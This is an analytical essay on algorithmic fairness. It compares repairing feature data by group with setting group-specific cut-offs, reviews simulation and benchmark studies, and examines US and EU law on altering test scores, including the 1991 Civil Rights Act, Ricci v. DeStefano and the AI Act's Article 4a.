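A researcher needs the correct labels as well as the biased ones to find out whether a fairer classifier is also more accurate. Real data sets rarely include both, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated them. They based one simulation on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending from a Florida county, and trained classifiers that differed only in how strongly they pushed the groups' selection rates together. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones.

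Wick and colleagues built the equal-groups assumption into the simulator by making the unbiased labels independent of the protected attribute, and they say their conclusions may not apply where the assumption fails. The result is still not trivial, because a classifier that decides at random is also fair under this assumption but is not accurate. Their method adds a fairness penalty during training instead of editing the features, so they tested the general idea and not the disparate impact remover.

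They distinguish label bias, where the recorded outcomes are wrong, from selection bias, where the people in the data are unrepresentative. Their penalty, calculated on a large set of people without labels, worked against both, while the other fairness methods they tried worked only against label bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and reports that reweighting, which gives some rows more influence in training, corrected selection bias but not label bias, nearly the opposite of the earlier result. The study also concludes that minimising a measure of unfairness does not always produce the fairest distribution.

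Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, reach a partly unfavourable result by proof. They assume that equal shares of two groups are truly qualified, and then bias the training data against group B in two ways: some of its qualified members go missing, and others get the label "unqualified". Ordinary training on such data can end up rejecting everybody in group B. Training under a rule called equal opportunity, which requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group's people with positive labels, recovers the best possible classifier under fairly mild conditions. If group B makes up no more than a third of the population and the natural error rate in the labels is below a quarter, it works for almost any amount of bias. (The proof assumes unlimited data.)

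Requiring equal selection rates, which is closer to the aim of repair, fails when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of group B's qualified members are missing. Only a third of the remaining members of group B are qualified. The best classifier would accept half of group A and a third of those remaining in group B, so a rule requiring equal rates would exclude that classifier.

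Full repair would cause a similar error. Someone in the middle of group B in the population would rank above two thirds of group B in the data, and repair would match them with someone who really is at the 67th percentile of group A. So the groups must be equal among the people in the data as well as in the population.

Blum and Stangl say that requiring equal selection rates has similar limits under label bias. But changing labels doesn't remove anyone from the data, so the best classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups and satisfies the requirement.

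Repair can help with biased labels even though it leaves them unchanged. Suppose three quarters of applicants are from group A, everyone with a certain repaired score is qualified, and past managers hired all the qualified applicants from group A but only half of those from group B. Of the people with that score, 87.5% have the label "hired", so a classifier that can't tell the groups apart will accept them all. In effect, it judges group B mostly by the decisions managers made about group A. The benefit depends on group A being large. If three quarters of applicants came from group B and managers had rejected 70% of its qualified members, only 47.5% of people with that score would have the label "hired", and the classifier would reject qualified people from both groups.

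Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend Blum and Stangl's result to other kinds of bias, fairness rules and data. They prove that, for any distribution, an equal opportunity constraint recovers the most accurate classifier on the unbiased data, provided that this classifier is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. Both results concern constraints on training, not edits to features.

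Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, come closer to repair because they edit the data before training. They imagine a world in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. In a loan example, this means removing its effects on an applicant's debt, the amount they ask to borrow, and the risk that they won't repay. They prove that in such a world several fairness criteria that normally conflict can all hold at once, and that fairness and accuracy are compatible. The disparate impact remover, by contrast, changes only the features and doesn't use a causal model.

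Leininger and colleagues tested two other editing methods, fairadapt and residual-based warping, on simulated data and on US mortgage records. In the simulation they knew what the fair world looked like, so they could check the edited data against it. For the mortgages they could only check whether a classifier trained on the edited data still lost accuracy as they tightened a fairness constraint, and it did not. This is good evidence that the editing removed the conflict between fairness and accuracy within the data. But it can't show that the original gap was unjust, because the method assumes that it was.

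Fairness methods don't always help when labels are biased. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) includes tests on face photographs with two levels of label bias. At the higher level, ordinary training reached 77.0% accuracy, with a gap of 25 percentage points between the groups' selection rates. FairBatch, an existing method that adjusts the training batches to reduce such gaps, reached 72.1% accuracy with about the same gap.

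### The Texas top ten percent plan

Feldman and colleagues write that their approach resembles existing selection practices, such as the 1997 Texas law on university admissions, which in effect treats each high school as a group. Admitting everyone above the 90th percentile of their own school selects the same people as fully repairing grades by school and then applying one statewide cut-off.

The plan makes sense under the equal-groups assumption. If talent is spread evenly across schools but teaching and money are not, the best student at a poor school may have as much potential as the best student at a rich one, despite lower test scores. Someone who thinks test scores measure readiness for college equally well everywhere would object that the plan passes over better-prepared students at strong schools.

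The plan equalises selection rates between schools, but not between races. In a school with 100 Black and 100 white students where 16 of the top 20 are white, the plan admits 16% of the white students and 4% of the Black students. It narrows a racial gap only to the extent that the gap comes from differences between schools. Repairing by race would also address the gap within schools, but the university would have to use each applicant's race.

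### Repairing once for every user

Repair is also practical for whoever publishes the data. A testing agency or credit bureau could repair its scores once and supply only the repaired version to thousands of employers or lenders. Each could then train any classifier it liked and keep the classifier secret.

This arrangement would solve two problems with having companies repair their own data. A company that never receives the original scores can't go back to them, so the method no longer depends on the company's good faith. The company also doesn't need to know anyone's group, because the publisher can repair each new applicant's score before passing it on. Zehlike and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which an impartial agent such as a regulator transforms the data before the decision-maker sees them. Companies could still combine the repaired scores with their own data, which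 the publisher doesn't control.

The larger difficulty is that different users want to know different things. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* that for every classifier anyone might train to be fair, the groups must have nearly identical distributions, which they call "absurd". They instead look for the smallest change to the data that makes the best classifier for a given task fair, even if no one knows in advance how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the others.

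The equal-groups assumption is about a particular trait, but one column can be evidence of many. Supporters of full repair would reply that the assumption calls for identical distributions, but that depends on which trait the column is being used to measure. The length of someone's career breaks may be a distorted measure of their ability, so an employer might reasonably want the gap between men and women removed. A pension adviser who uses the same column to estimate missed contributions needs the gap left in, because the women with longer breaks did pay in for fewer years.

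## The objection that repair is unequal treatment by group

In the ten-applicant example, two people have the same original test score, 60, but after full repair only the one from group B gets a job. Critics object that these two people differ only by group, so the company is still deciding by group, but when it prepares the data instead of in the classifier. The objection has legal force in the United States, where Congress banned a very similar way of scoring employment tests in 1991.

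### One repaired cut-off is two raw cut-offs

Suppose a company uses a single feature, repairs it fully, and accepts everyone with a repaired score of at least $c$. Leaving aside ties, we can work backwards from the repaired score to the original score $y$ of someone in group $x$:

$$F_A^{-1}(F_x(y)) \ge c \iff F_x(y) \ge F_A(c) \iff y \ge F_x^{-1}(F_A(c))$$

The last expression is each group's passing score on the original test. It is the original score whose rank within the group matches the rank of $c$ in the common distribution. Among the ten applicants, repair subtracts five points in group A and adds five in group B, so a repaired 64 is an original 69 in group A and an original 59 in group B. In the invented SAT data, a repaired cut-off of 625 corresponds to original scores of 750 for women and 500 for men. A company that left its data alone and openly applied these group-specific cut-offs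 would select the same people.

Partial repair has the same effect on a smaller scale. At a repair level of 0.5, the ten applicants face cut-offs of 66.5 or 61.5 on their original scores, depending on their group.

With several features, the company uses a different formula for each group instead of a different cut-off. Suppose a classifier adds two points for each year of experience to an applicant's test score. Repair subtracts five test points and one year of experience from everyone in group A and adds the same amounts for everyone in group B. This is equivalent to using the original data and subtracting seven points from each total in group A and adding seven to each total in group B. If the groups also differ in the spread of their values, the equivalent formula gives a year of experience a different weight in each group.

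Supporters of repair can accept that it is equivalent to setting group-specific cut-offs and still defend it, because a single cut-off treats groups unequally if the test understates one group's skill. But repair then needs as much justification as group-specific cut-offs would, even when it is described as data preparation.

### Score norming in the 1980s

The U.S. Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, once used a procedure close to full repair. Its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) measured cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor abilities. The service combined each applicant's results into five scores for different families of jobs, then converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or other). According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and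 a white applicant with 327 could both receive a 70. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group.

That percentile is the rank $F_x(y)$, which full repair calculates first. Full repair then converts the rank to a score on a common scale, using the same conversion for everybody, so the order of the applicants doesn't change. If both methods rank people against the same comparison groups, they select the same people.

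The National Academies committee estimated the effects of this norming. It assumed that minority applicants scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average, and that the service referred the top fifth of majority applicants. The service would then refer 4% of minority applicants if it ranked everyone by raw score, and 20% if it used within-group percentiles. Switching to percentiles would lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test slightly overpredicted the performance of Black workers, as some evidence suggested, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18.

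The committee argued for adjusting scores even if the test was unbiased, because a test that predicts performance only modestly rejects many people who would have done the job well, and these mistakes are more common in the lower-scoring group. One study covered 91 white and 45 Black carpenters. Among those whom supervisors rated as good workers, 15% of the white carpenters and 50% of the Black carpenters failed the test. But among those who passed, supervisors rated 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black carpenters as poor workers. The test was therefore unfair to Black carpenters by the first standard and to white carpenters by the second.

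This argument also suggests how large an adjustment should be. In the simplest case, the committee's performance-based rule adds $(1 - r^2)m$ points to each minority score, where $m$ is the gap between the group averages and $r$ is the correlation between test score and job performance. With a correlation of 0.3, the rule closes 91% of the gap, much like a repair level of 0.91. With a perfect test ($r = 1$), it would close none. Someone who rejects the equal-groups assumption could therefore still support partial repair.

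William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, considered the norming intentional racial discrimination and therefore illegal. The committee also worried that employers might assume two people with a 70 had the same raw score or would perform equally well, and that some applicants might claim minority status to get a higher score. Repaired data creates the same incentive. In the ten-applicant example, an applicant with a 60 would gain ten points by claiming to belong to group B.

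Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, was more sceptical of the scientific case for such adjustments. She argued that valid, unbiased tests will often produce unequal selection rates as long as groups differ widely in job-related skills. Employers can therefore often avoid disparate impact only through disparate treatment.

### What the 1991 ban covers

Section 106 of the U.S. *Civil Rights Act of 1991* prohibits adjusting people's scores on employment-related tests because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" such tests on those grounds. The provision therefore rules out both repair and group-specific cut-offs for these test scores.

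The ban applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and certain training committees when they select or refer people for jobs or promotions. It does not cover university admissions, lending or housing, which have their own laws, and its protected attributes do not include age or disability. It also applies only to "employment related tests", which the Act does not define.

Soon afterwards, the Wisconsin Attorney General's advisory opinion *OAG 18-92* (1992) read the term narrowly. Wisconsin normally sent a hiring agency the names of the top five to ten scorers on a civil service exam. If the agency had an approved affirmative action plan, the state could add up to three qualified women or members of specified racial groups to the interview list. The opinion concluded that this was lawful because a test is a measuring device and the additions did not change anyone's score. It found that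 Congress was aiming at race norming like that used with the GATB, in which the employer receives an altered score.

On this reading, a repaired test score is close to the core of what the ban covers, while a repaired column for career breaks may be outside it. It is less clear whether the ban covers the output of a hiring classifier. The opinion cites a dictionary that defines a test as "a technique for measuring objectively an individual's personal characteristics, potentialities, or accomplishments", and many companies would describe their hiring software in much the same way.

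Supporters of repair might argue that correcting a distorted score is different from norming an accurate one. The legislative history gives them some support. According to the Wisconsin Attorney General, Representative Edwards, who chaired the subcommittee that examined the bill, wrote in a memorandum that the ban did not prohibit efforts to make a test employment-related by ensuring that it treats all applicants equally. But the text of section 106 contains no exception for adjustments that make a score more accurate. An employer relying on Edwards's memorandum would also need evidence beyond a gap in average scores that the test was distorted.

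The general rule against disparate treatment still applies to features that section 106 doesn't cover. Section 107 of the same Act makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in an employment practice, even if the employer had other motives. An employer also can't use business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination.

The Act's remedies also discourage repair. It allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact, and caps them at $50,000 to $300,000 per person depending on the employer's size. A company that leaves a gap alone therefore risks less under this part of the law than one that repairs it and loses in court.

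### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The leading case on changing test results to avoid disparate impact is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. White candidates passed at much higher rates:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58.1%) | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
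| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

The selection ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.59, well below four-fifths. The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers on the list, so the gap was even wider for the jobs open at the time. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. Of the nine eligible for captain, seven were white and two were Hispanic.

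Firefighters on both sides threatened to sue, and the city threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued the city for disparate treatment. The city replied that it would have faced a disparate impact claim if it had used the results.

The Court ruled against the city by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results solely because the higher scorers were white, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful justification. The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact could never justify such a decision, or could justify it only if the employer was actually breaking the law. The city and the federal government argued that good faith should be enough. The Court chose a standard in between, requiring the employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did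 not act.

A low selection ratio alone doesn't meet that standard. The city also needed strong evidence either that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less effect on minority candidates, and it had neither. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed officers, ridden along with them and drawn the questions from approved training material. The city suggested it could have counted the written exam for 30% of the total instead of 60%, which would have put three Black candidates in contention for the open jobs. The Court found no evidence that this weighting was equally valid, and added that changing it could well have violated the ban on altering scores by race.

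The city also suggested rounding scores to the nearest whole number and treating everyone with the same rounded score as tied. The Court held that the city would have violated the ban if it had seen the results and then adopted this method to make minority scores look higher. The Court did not suggest that a strong basis in evidence would excuse the violation.

The Court gave employers much more freedom in designing a test. Before giving one, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. The company behind New Haven's exams deliberately surveyed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters when it analysed the jobs, and two-thirds of the oral examiners belonged to minorities. The Court treated these steps as evidence in favour of the exams. But once an employer has set the rules and people have prepared for months, it may not discard the results because of the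 candidates' race without the strong basis in evidence.

An insurance licensing exam in Illinois gives an idea of how much test design alone can narrow a gap. Under a legal settlement, the test's developers favoured questions on which Black and white candidates did similarly well, and scored everyone the same way. The National Academies report that this narrowed the gap only modestly. The questions with the smallest gaps tend to be very easy or very hard, and the settlement also required the developers to avoid very hard ones.

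Feldman and colleagues saw that *Ricci* was a problem for their method. In an appendix, they note that New Haven's response to disparate impact was itself disparate treatment and that any repair has to deal with this circularity, but they don't propose a way to do so.

Repair resembles designing a test, in that a company can choose the transformation and train its classifier before anyone applies. But it also resembles rescoring, because the company must then look up each applicant's group and convert the score accordingly. Repairing each batch of applicants separately is harder to defend, because the company adjusts the scores after seeing how each group performed. Using data on race only to choose better questions, and then scoring everyone with one formula, is much easier to defend.

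### What legal scholars conclude

Scholars disagree about how much freedom *Ricci* leaves to people who build algorithms. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) argues that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards risks the kind of claim that New Haven lost, so developers should build in non-discrimination from the start. The disparate impact remover seems to follow this advice because it repairs the data before training. But the company also converts each new applicant's score every time it uses the classifier, and the advice doesn't address that step.

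In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Kim reads *Ricci* more narrowly. New Haven upset the expectations of people who had already taken an exam, whereas an employer who audits an algorithm and changes it for future applicants takes nothing from anyone. This is a good defence of auditing and of retraining a classifier without a suspicious feature. It is a weaker defence of repair, because the rejected applicant from group A can object to their score without claiming any right to the old algorithm.

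Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, separates the decision to reject an old algorithm from the decision to adopt a new one, and argues that different legal requirements apply to each. On this view, a company could abandon a classifier because its results were unequal, as long as the replacement was itself lawful. *Ricci* limits even the first decision when people have relied on the old process, though few applicants spend months preparing for a particular algorithm. Repair runs into difficulty at the second decision, because the replacement treats an original value of 60 differently depending on the applicant's group.

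In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that the law does not forbid every use of race inside an algorithm, and that an algorithm may sometimes use race to decide how to interpret other information. For instance, if a feature predicted performance well in one group and badly in another, a classifier that knew the group could give the feature the right weight in each. Repair removes the gap between groups without checking whether the feature predicts differently in each, so Hellman's argument supports repair only when there is separate evidence that the feature means something different in each group.

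Bent goes further in his 2020 article *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, which concludes that both Title VII and the Constitution leave room for race-aware algorithms. His Title VII argument draws on cases about voluntary affirmative action, such as *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court let an employer and a union adopt reasonable race-conscious measures that helped people who had not themselves been victims of discrimination. But *Weber* came before the ban on altering test scores, and Bent's constitutional argument came before the Court's 2023 decision on university admissions.

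Barocas and Selbst are less optimistic about existing law. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), they call for "a wholesale reexamination" of what discrimination and fairness mean, partly because attempts to correct biased data can themselves look like disparate treatment. Nachbar replies that the problem is less new than it seems, because discrimination law developed to deal with institutions whose rules produced unequal results. He thinks it already provides most of the answers for algorithms.

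Xiang starts from the conflict between technical methods, most of which use protected attributes, and American law, which favors decisions that ignore them. She suggests using causal inference to bring the two closer, by basing corrections on evidence of what caused a gap. This would answer the complaint that full repair removes every gap regardless of its source. But it would require much better evidence than most employers have, and even a well-supported correction to a test score would still be an adjustment by race.

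### After *Students for Fair Admissions*

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. It also found the universities' goals too vague for a court to measure. Repair has a precise goal, which would answer the objection about vagueness, but that goal is close to the racial balancing that the Court condemned. A public university that repaired exam scores by race would be in a very weak legal position.

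The decision did not interpret Title VII, so it doesn't directly govern private employers, but their legal risk has grown. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously held that members of majority groups don't need extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim. The rejected applicant from group A could therefore sue on the same terms as anyone else. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took the position in March 2025 guidance that an interest in diversity does not justify employment decisions motivated by race.

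The strong-basis defence in *Ricci* also depends on how likely an employer is to lose a disparate impact case. If courts adopted the view in the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 that the federal disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, employers would face less liability and so have less justification for a race-conscious response. Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, as Oxford University Press summarises it, had already suggested that disparate impact laws may conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a question the majority left open.

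Methods that apply one rule to everyone have fared better in court, even when the people who chose them were thinking about race. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a decision upholding the admissions policy of a selective public high school in Virginia, which reserves places for top students from each middle school. Like the Texas plan, the policy groups students by school. In July 2025, however, the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against choosing neutral criteria as proxies for race.

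### Credit

Lenders face a more basic obstacle, because they often don't know an applicant's group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, or considering either when assessing the applicant. Mortgage lenders must collect this data for monitoring, but they still can't use it to decide who gets a loan.

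A lender could estimate race from surnames and addresses and use those estimates to repair the data. The legal objection would still apply, because the lender would still be adjusting applications by race. The estimates would also introduce errors, since applicants placed in the wrong group would receive the wrong adjustment.

The rules on age are looser. A statistically sound scoring system may use an applicant's age, but may not count it against anyone aged 62 or over. Feldman and colleagues repaired a German credit data set for two age groups, divided at 25. On features where older applicants had better values, full repair would lower those values, including for people over 62. An American lender could hardly reconcile that with the rule.

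### The European Union

The EU's AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces that provision, Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The new article took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

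The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. National Law Review reported that in January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" test. The final text keeps the test.

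These conditions suit an audit better than repair. An auditor can use data on ethnicity once, fix the classifier and delete the data. A company using the disparate impact remover has to ask every new applicant for their ethnicity for as long as it uses the classifier, even if it deletes each answer after converting the score. A regulator could reasonably ask why a method that needs the data only during training would not be enough. The ban on sharing would also make it harder for a central publisher to repair scores for many employers, since an employer relying on Article 4a could not pass on its applicants' ethnicity.

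Sex and age are not among the EU's special categories of data, so an employer can repair data by sex or age without relying on Article 4a, though ordinary data protection law still applies. The article also permits most organisations to use special category data to look for bias but does not require them to look. Providers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but it will not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

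Even when the law permits processing someone's ethnicity, equality law still governs whether they may be treated differently because of it. The EU's Court of Justice has set limits on preferences in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could put a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex ahead of a better qualified one. Full repair by sex can automatically rank a candidate with a lower original score above one with a higher original score. To defend it, an employer would have to show that the repaired score is a better measure of qualification than the original.

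## The case for separate cut-offs instead of repaired data

A company that repairs a single score is in effect applying a different cut-off to each group, so it could skip the repair and set the cut-offs directly. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this is also the most accurate way to reach equal selection rates. The company should first estimate each person's chance of a positive label, such as repaying a loan, as well as it can, using the protected attribute along with everything else. It should adjust for equal rates only when it turns those estimates into decisions.

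### The most accurate rule for given selection rates

Let $p$ be the probability that a person has a positive label, given their features and group. Let $d$ be 1 if the company selects that person and 0 if it doesn't. A company that rejected everyone would be right about all the people with negative labels. Selecting someone instead gains a correct decision with probability $p$ and loses one with probability $1 - p$, so

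$$\text{expected accuracy} = \Pr(\text{negative label}) + \mathbb{E}[d\,(2p - 1)]$$

With no limit on the gap between groups, the company should select everyone whose $p$ is above 0.5. If it must instead select 30% of each group, the number of places for each group is fixed, and under the formula, the company should give them to the people in that group with the highest $p$. Selecting someone with a 50% chance instead of someone in the same group with a 70% chance reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4.

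Filling each group's places from the top amounts to setting a cut-off for that group. So by the theorem, the most accurate rule that meets a given limit on the selection ratio, or on the difference between the rates, selects a person in group $z$ when $p \ge t_z$. No other rule with the same selection rates is more accurate. (The proof assumes that $p$ varies continuously, so that ties don't matter.) Lipton and colleagues add that the best rule still has this form if the company also promises that nobody in the disadvantaged group will lose a place they would otherwise have had.

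The cut-offs should not usually move equally far. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives a formula for a limit on the difference between two groups' rates. If the advantaged group makes up a share $\pi_1$ of the population and the other group a share $\pi_0$, the cut-offs are

$$t_1 = \frac12 + \frac{t}{2\pi_1}, \qquad t_0 = \frac12 - \frac{t}{2\pi_0}$$

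where $t$ is larger when the limit is stricter. With shares of 80% and 20% and $t = 0.08$, the cut-offs are 0.55 and 0.30, so the smaller group's cut-off moves four times as far. Among 1,000 people, selecting two more from the smaller group raises its rate by one percentage point, but lowering the larger group's rate by one point means rejecting eight people. The 2015 repair, by contrast, moves two groups equally far whatever their sizes.

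*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the theorem to partial equality and to many other fairness measures. For some of those measures, the best rule can prefer people with a lower chance of success, but for selection rates it always takes those with the highest chance. The result covers every decision rule, including those that start from edited data, so repair can match the best cut-offs but can't beat them. That limit assumes the company knows the true probabilities. If it has only estimates, the company may do worse than the theorem implies.

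### Experiments with hidden group labels

Lipton and colleagues argued mainly against methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in the finished classifier. These methods appeal to people who want equal rates without treating anyone differently by group. Their experiments used a method by Zafar and colleagues, which adds a constraint during training to weaken the link between the protected attribute and the predictions.

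The first experiment simulated 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. Men averaged 11 years of work experience and women 5. Past hiring depended only on experience, and an applicant with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. The data also included hair length, which was longer for women. (The printed formulas give longer hair to the more experienced group, but the text clearly says that women had longer hair.) The constrained classifier brought the selection ratio to 1.05 by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired long-haired men who would have been rejected under the old practice.

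The second experiment used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels had a selection ratio of 0.714. Zafar and colleagues' method raised it to 0.776 at most. Group-specific cut-offs raised it to 0.783 at the same accuracy as that method. Raising it to nearly 1 lowered accuracy by less than one further percentage point.

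The advantage at equal accuracy was therefore tiny, and the methods differed more in how far they could narrow the gap in selection rates. They also chose different people. The constraint took places away from 43 applicants, 5 of whom were women with records that resembled men's. A classifier trained to predict sex from the features did only slightly better than chance, but the constraint still acted on those weak clues about sex.

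On five public data sets, separate cut-offs usually gave a much better ratio of selection rates than Zafar and colleagues' constrained method at the same accuracy. The ratio was 0.53 against 0.29 for predicting high incomes, and 1.00 against 0.69 for predicting which employees would leave. On a bank marketing data set, both methods came close to equality. Approximations in the constrained method caused some of its shortfall on the other data sets, and on credit card data they lowered both its accuracy and its ratio.

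Better training would not remove the underlying problem. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that the best prediction that hides the group depends on both the person's expected outcome and how strongly their features point to one group. Two women with the same expected outcome can get different predictions because one has features more typical of men. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) finds the same pattern for equal opportunity, where the best group-blind rule estimates how likely the person is to belong to each group and adjusts the cut-off accordingly.

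None of these experiments tested the disparate impact remover, which Lipton and colleagues mention only as an alternative approach. It doesn't hide the group in the same way, because the company uses each applicant's group to convert their values. It would also do well in the hair-length simulation. Full repair would give men and women the same distribution of hair length, and hair length was unrelated to experience within each sex, so repaired hair length would not help predict the labels. With enough data, a classifier would ignore it and rank people by repaired experience, which keeps the order within each sex. The classifier would then select the same people as the best cut-offs.

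### Several features

That simulation had only one useful feature, and with one feature repair and cut-offs coincide. The case for cut-offs is stronger when a classifier combines several. Suppose its score is $w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2$, and the groups' distributions on each feature have the same shape but different centres and spreads. Repair then replaces each value $y_j$ in group $x$ with $a_{xj} + b_{xj} y_j$, and the score becomes

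$$(w_1 a_{x1} + w_2 a_{x2}) + w_1 b_{x1}\, y_1 + w_2 b_{x2}\, y_2$$

The part in brackets is the same for everyone in the group. If repair only shifts values up or down, both $b$'s are 1, so repair keeps the order within the group and in effect only moves the group's cut-off.

When the groups differ in spread, repair also stretches or squeezes the values. In the invented SAT data, it multiplies differences between women's scores by 0.75 and differences between men's by 1.5. Suppose a classifier adds 20 points to the repaired score for each year of experience, and experience has the same distribution in both groups, so repair doesn't change it. A year of experience is then worth about 27 original SAT points for a woman and 13 for a man.

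This can reverse the order of two people of the same sex. Suppose one woman has a test score of 600 and two years of experience, and another has 550 and four years. On the original data, the first woman leads by 640 to 630. Repair changes their test scores to 512.5 and 475, which puts the second woman ahead by 555 to 552.5. Among men, the error goes the other way, and repair favours the man with the better test score. A man with a test score of 450 and two years of experience trails one with 400 and five years by 490 to 500 before repair, but leads by 590 to 575 afterwards.

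Retraining doesn't solve this. If a year should be worth 20 original SAT points for both sexes, it should be worth 15 repaired points for women and 30 for men. A linear classifier without sex as an input must use the same rate for everyone, so its rate will be wrong for at least one sex.

But the stretching might be justified. Perhaps the test compresses men's scores, so that 50 points between two men reflect as large a difference in skill as 100 points between two women. The repaired scale would then be the right one, and a single formula on the original scale would misjudge people. A model that takes sex as an input could learn this from the labels by giving the test a different weight for each sex, whereas repair assumes that the scales differ in this way. Learning the weights is better if there are plenty of reliable labels for both groups, but if one group has few people, the learned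 weights could be further off than the assumption.

Repair can also be applied after the features have been combined. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) shows that when the group is known, the most accurate prediction with the same distribution in every group is a repaired version of the ordinary prediction. If $p$ is the original prediction for someone in group $x$, and $F_x$ is now the distribution of predictions in that group, the new prediction is

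$$\bar p = \sum_{g} \pi_g\, F_g^{-1}(F_x(p))$$

This is the formula for full repair, except that the target is an average weighted by group size instead of a median. According to Divol and Gaucher, applying one cut-off to this repaired prediction gives the most accurate classifier with equal selection rates. If the earlier cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.30 equalise the rates, a person exactly at either cut-off has a repaired prediction of 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.5. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) also applies Feldman and colleagues' partial repair to predictions. Supporters of separate cut-offs can therefore accept the mathematics of repair and object only to applying it to each feature separately.

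### Repair and cut-offs on the same data

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, compared the two approaches. They trained neural networks on five data sets, using AIF360's disparate impact remover and, separately, group-specific cut-offs on the original network's scores. They measured how much each method reordered people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Cut-offs don't change the order, so their tau is always 1.

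| Data set | Tau within each group after repair | Gap in selection rates: original / repair / cut-offs (points) | Accuracy: original / repair / cut-offs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 0.73, 0.76 | 26.0 / 16.4 / 0.5 | 80.6 / 82.5 / 79.3 |
| COMPAS | 0.88, 0.96 | 37.6 / 33.2 / 1.4 | 75.8 / 75.3 / 72.7 |
| Dutch census | 0.99, 0.99 | 31.8 / 43.2 / 2.0 | 81.2 / 78.6 / 76.3 |
| Law students | 0.88, 0.86 | 19.7 / 18.4 / 0.2 | 90.3 / 90.3 / 89.2 |
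| School students | 0.89, 0.89 | 10.4 / 6.5 / 7.1 | 75.9 / 75.9 / 72.8 |

A tau of 0.73 among women in the income data means that repair reversed the order of about 14% of the pairs of women. Some of this would happen without repair, because training a second network on the same data also changes the order a little. Goethals and colleagues also measured how often each network ranked a person with a positive label above one with a negative label. Repair lowered this figure by at most 0.001, and raised it from 0.803 to 0.817 for the school students. On these data, then, the misordering expected in theory did little or no damage.

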